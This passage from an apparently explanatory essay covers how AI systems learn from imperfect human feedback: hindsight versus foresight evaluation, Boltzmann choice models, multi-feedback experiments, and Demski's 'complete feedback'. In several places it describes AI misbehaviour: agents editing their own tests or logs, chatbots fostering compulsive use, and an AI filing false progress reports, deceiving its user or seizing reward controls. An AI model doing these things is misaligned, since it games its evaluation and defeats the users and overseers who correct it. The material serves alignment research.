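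Hindsight is better for the shopping chatbot, because customers can't know a television's resolution beforehand and the chatbot can't change it. The same goes for advice on a train connection or a recipe, where the user soon finds out whether it worked. Foresight is better when the AI can influence the evidence, as when a software agent writes its own tests or edits the logs. A programmer can see that ten identical tests are inadequate before anyone runs them, whereas a perfect test score afterwards would be misleading.

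When harm is rare, an evaluator who compares single results in hindsight will usually see the risky action turn out well. RLHS trains on comparisons, so for risky choices a developer should show evaluators many simulated results at once, such as 92 satisfied clients and eight lost ones, or ask them for numbers instead of comparisons.

Evaluators could combine the methods by studying past results and then judging new actions in advance. This could improve their forecasts, as long as they learn why the past actions worked. An evaluator who learns only that summaries with a certain tone lead to correct loan decisions would start to approve of that tone, and the exploit would return.

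### When neither method works

People may approve of some harmful actions both before and after the consequences appear. *Position* describes a user whose speculative late-night chat turned into days of continuous use. The chatbot kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency while the user slept and ate badly. Someone judging each reply in advance could find it supportive. A user in that state might also rate the conversation highly afterwards, because the chatbot had changed what they believed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests that future systems could aim for long-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust. Aiming for retention would make this problem worse, since a user who can't stop talking to a chatbot would count as a success. An evaluator would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as how the user is sleeping or what their friends think.

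Neither method gives reliable feedback on a plan whose main effects are decades away and unlike anything people have seen, because a simulator would have as little evidence as the evaluator. A single irreversible action that the evaluator doesn't understand is just as difficult, because MONA offers no protection within one step and a simulation helps only if the simulator predicts the harm. A developer could divide the action into smaller steps that people can check and reverse, but some actions, such as releasing a new organism, can't be divided that way.

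## Can an AI learn how to read several kinds of imperfect feedback?

People can misjudge an action both before and after they see its consequences, but they do so in different situations. A developer may therefore want an AI to learn from both kinds of judgement, as well as from ratings, corrections and other feedback. The AI then has to combine this feedback into one estimate of what people want. The mathematics is fairly simple, but it relies on assumptions about people that their feedback can't confirm.

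### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have listed. Each option c stands for some behaviour by the AI, ψ(c). The person picks among the options by the Boltzmann rule:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of that behaviour, and β is the person's reliability, as before.

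The rule also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it finish what it was doing, so the robot can infer that the person prefers it to stay where it is. A designer who writes a reward function also chooses it from all the functions they could have written. The AI treats that function as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind, and stays unsure about other situations. That seems a sensible way to interpret the crash penalties that driving researchers had adjusted until their cars drove well.

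Jeon and colleagues interpret punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected. This fits the finding that people scored the same step by a virtual dog differently depending on how the dog had behaved before.

### Two answers, one belief

Suppose the email assistant knows that a blunt email has a 30% chance of losing the client, but not how much the user would mind. It considers a loss of 10 and a loss of 1 equally likely. Asking first is worth 0.5 in both cases, while sending is worth −2 if the loss is 10 and 0.7 if it is 1.

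The user says that asking is better than sending, and also rates sending "poor", the lowest of three grades. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people rate an option by comparing a noisy impression of its value with cut-off points between grades. If this user's cut-off for "poor" is −1, the probability that they rate sending "poor" is σ(−1 − value), where value is the value of sending and σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula.

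| | Losing the client costs 10 | Losing the client costs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the user prefers asking | σ(2.5) = 0.92 | σ(−0.2) = 0.45 |
| Belief after the comparison | 67% | 33% |
| Chance that the user rates sending "poor" | σ(1) = 0.73 | σ(−1.7) = 0.15 |
| Belief after both answers | 91% | 9% |

At each step, the assistant multiplies its belief in each possibility by the chance of getting the user's answer if that possibility were true, then rescales its beliefs to add up to 100%. The order of the answers makes no difference, and nobody has to decide how many comparisons a rating is worth. But the assistant needs to know how strict the user is. If the user calls anything worth less than 1 "poor", the rating is weaker evidence and the final belief should be 77% instead of 91%.

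Multiplying is also correct only if the mistakes in the two answers are independent. Suppose losing the client would really lower the user's utility by 10, but the user thinks the risk is only 2%. The user then values sending at 0.8, so they will probably prefer it to asking and grade it better than "poor". An assistant that assumes the user knows the true risk becomes 96% sure that losing the client would lower their utility by only 1. Asking more questions would probably make it even more confident in this wrong figure.

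The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path probably thought a correction wouldn't be enough. The AI can also work out which kind of feedback it would learn most from, and ask for that. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were better for later refinements.

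### People don't just make random mistakes

The Boltzmann rule is reasonable if we know only how much people lose on average by choosing badly, because it is then the distribution that assumes the least about their mistakes. But we often know more. In the cold-water experiment, for example, most students chose to repeat the trial with more pain. Under the Boltzmann rule, people choose the worse of two options at most half the time on average, unless β is negative. An AI using the rule would therefore probably conclude that the students liked the extra pain.

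*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that models of feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can judge things that a novice can't, a doctor may check an AI's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and people learn and get tired during a session. This is a position paper and doesn't test a better model. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) suggests recording the evaluator's state, such as their knowledge and tiredness, with each piece of feedback.

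A more detailed model could correct for some of these effects, but the developer would need a way to get one. It would be convenient if the AI could learn people's goals and their typical mistakes together, only by watching what people do.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an AI can't learn how to read imperfect feedback. They describe a person as a reward function R plus a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

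Suppose a user always asks before sending a blunt email. Here are four explanations:

- The user wants to keep clients and plans well.
- The user wants to lose clients and plans as badly as possible.
- The user wants nothing and acts from habit.
- The user wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, each for its own sake.

All four can be made to predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the person for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, and it still can't tell which explanation is right. Without further assumptions, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the AI's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

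Scientists often choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't work here, if "simple" means describable by a short program in a reasonable programming language. The habit explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The opposite of any explanation is almost as simple, because it only adds two minus signs. They also argue, without a full proof, that the explanation people would accept is more complex, since it has to include the strength of each bias.

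The same problem affects feedback, because answering a question is behaviour too. In the Boltzmann rule, changing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So an AI can't tell from someone's comparisons whether they are picking the better option or the worse one. Jeon and colleagues avoid this by assuming β is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they define what counts as a mistake. They think people must share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For example, a developer might assume that users who regret an action as soon as they see its result made a mistake. The developer could also watch people do tasks whose goals are known, learn what mistakes they make, and assume that they make similar ones elsewhere. Neither assumption is always true, but a small set of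 such assumptions might be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data.

### Training on several kinds at once

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, mostly walking, swimming and driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between such groups. A program generated all the feedback from the true rewards or from expert agents.

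Every kind of feedback could train a good agent in some of the tasks, and other kinds often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The last two kinds generally worked best, and they worked well despite random noise. But the scores for groups were averages of the true rewards. Their success shows that accurate rewards are useful, as expected, but people are bad at giving them.

Metz and colleagues combined several kinds of feedback by training a separate reward model on each and averaging the models' predictions. The combination did as well as the best single kind of feedback in a running task, but no better than the average single kind in a walking task.

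Baur and colleagues instead update a single belief about the rewards, much as in the email example. They used comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. For the stops, a simulated supervisor becomes more likely to stop the agent as its mistakes add up. In the table, an agent trained on the true rewards scores 100 and one that acts at random scores 0.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
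| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| Balancing a pole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

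The combination never did badly, whereas each kind of feedback on its own scored below 85 on at least two tasks. The combination also did much better than averaging separate reward models, which scored 47.3 on the grid with a trap and 59.9 on the landing task. However, the combination had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every method the same amount, mixtures still matched or beat the best single kind on the three control tasks, but one informative kind alone often did better on the grids.

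They also made one kind of feedback less reliable than the AI assumed. On the grids with a cliff and with rare rewards, the combination kept at least 90% of its score when the unreliable feedback was comparisons, ratings or stops. With unreliable demonstrations it kept only 38% to 50%, so adding other kinds of feedback doesn't always protect the AI from an unreliable one.

This feedback was simulated too. The simulated evaluators compared clips by the rewards in them, while real people seem to look further ahead. The tests also didn't include a false belief that affects every kind of feedback in the same way, like the user's wrong estimate of the risk.

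### Feedback on how to interpret feedback

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski argues that an AI shouldn't treat any kind of feedback as fully trustworthy, including feedback about which feedback to trust. The main example is language. Children hear speech full of mistakes, adults sometimes correct them wrongly, and the grammar rules they learn have exceptions. Yet nearly all children learn to speak correctly, and some end up speaking better than their teachers.

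An AI that learned this way could revise its interpretation of past feedback. It might discover that a user rates answers less carefully just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". To do this, the AI has to learn what kinds of mistake people make, not just give each answer a probability of being wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann proposed giving the AI the right assumptions about people. Demski points out that someone has to choose those assumptions and may get them wrong. If the AI learns them instead, someone has to choose how it learns them, and the same problem recurs at each further level. Demski wants a single learner that accepts feedback at all these levels and applies what it learns at one level to the others.

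People should also be able to criticise how an AI reached an answer, even when they can't fault the answer. Ruling out a bad way of reasoning teaches the AI very little. Suppose it gives a probability of 60% to an honest way of reasoning and 20% to each of two similar manipulative ones. If a person rules out one of the manipulative ones, the probabilities of the other two rescale to 75% and 25%, which makes the remaining manipulative one more likely. The AI needs to learn what was wrong with the rejected one. A separate component could learn this, but then people would need a way to correct that component too.

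Demski's first attempt at a design used quantilisation at every level, to choose the score, the reference behaviour, the degree of caution and the final output. Demski acknowledged that the design fails at one of its main aims, because the effect of each piece of feedback is fixed when the person gives it. A harmful initial procedure could also introduce subtle bugs into later ones and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to correct.

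One commenter suggested the AI should treat feedback as a message from someone trying to be understood. For instance, if a person says "don't go into the water", they probably don't want the robot to stand still, because they could have said "stand still" instead. Demski agreed that an AI needs to learn this, but objected that building in one model of communication would stop the AI from improving on it. The commenter largely accepted the criticism.

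### What rewards can't rule out

Demski later described the aim as complete feedback, meaning that the trainer can correct anything in the system, including its hidden assumptions. With partial feedback, the trainer can correct only some things, and the AI guesses the rest. Reinforcement learning is partial because the AI learns only from its observations and rewards.

Suppose an assistant is considering two explanations of its rewards:

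- The user rewards good work.
- Reward is whatever the user enters.

If the user enters a reward for a false progress report, the first explanation looks wrong and the second looks right. If the user discovers the lie and enters a penalty, the second explanation still fits, because no possible reward can count against it. An AI that acts on the second explanation has a reason to deceive the user or take over the controls.

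The user's mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose the first explanation assumes the user makes mistakes 5% of the time, and the user makes five in 100 rewards. If the second explanation includes a model of the user that correctly predicts all 100 rewards, including the mistakes, its odds relative to the first explanation increase by a factor of about 400 million. With complete feedback, the user could tell the AI not to treat the entered number as the goal.

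Demski explains this with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to statements through a market. Programs called traders bet on the statements, and those that bet well gain influence. Complete feedback would let the trainer add any trader to the market, including one that cancels out another trader's bets. The AI would also need to learn which feedback is legitimate, so that it doesn't trust approval it could get through manipulation.

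### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that logical induction is about beliefs, while the problem is about what an AI wants. He argued that being able to make an AI believe the sky is green doesn't make it easier to correct in the way that matters. Demski replied that predictions can act like choices when someone acts on them. Suppose an assistant does whatever it predicts it will do. Whether it predicts "I will ask first" or "I will send the email", the prediction will come true, so something other than accuracy has to decide between them.

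Byrnes agreed, and had no objection to feedback that only chooses between predictions like these, but worried about feedback that makes an AI's beliefs less accurate. Training keeps pushing the AI to predict well, so the AI may find a way around the correction. This seems a serious problem for Demski's own example, because the rewards really do come from whatever the user enters. It would be safer to let the AI believe this without making it the AI's goal. Byrnes suggested Demski's own remedy for the easy problem of wireheading, in which the AI judges its plans by its current utility function.

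Byrnes also doubted that the part of an AI that models the world has to consider every possible hypothesis. A developer could restrict it to a simpler type of model that can't contain a scheming agent. Demski's argument applies to systems that search a very wide range of hypotheses, and he and Byrnes didn't settle whether a powerful AI would need to search that widely.

### What nobody has worked out yet

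Complete feedback is still an informal idea. A reader asked for the mathematics, including how adding a trader works as feedback and whether ordinary reinforcement learning fits the same description, and Demski agreed that the idea needed a better explanation. Demski also hasn't defined legitimate feedback or said precisely in what sense such an AI would have no reason to avoid correction.

It is also unclear how the AI should update its beliefs. In a 2021 follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes hypotheses that judge one another as well as predicting the world. If an observation makes one hypothesis less credible, every hypothesis it supported should become less credible too, as should any that those supported. This seems to break the ordinary rules of probability, and Demski doesn't know what should replace them. A commenter thought a few people working part-time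 might solve this within a few years. Demski agreed that this problem alone might not take long, but expected it to be harder to solve while also meeting all the other requirements.

Even if the mathematics were worked out, people would still have to recognise a manipulative hypothesis inside the AI before they could reject it. Demski presents complete feedback as necessary for a safe system, but not sufficient.
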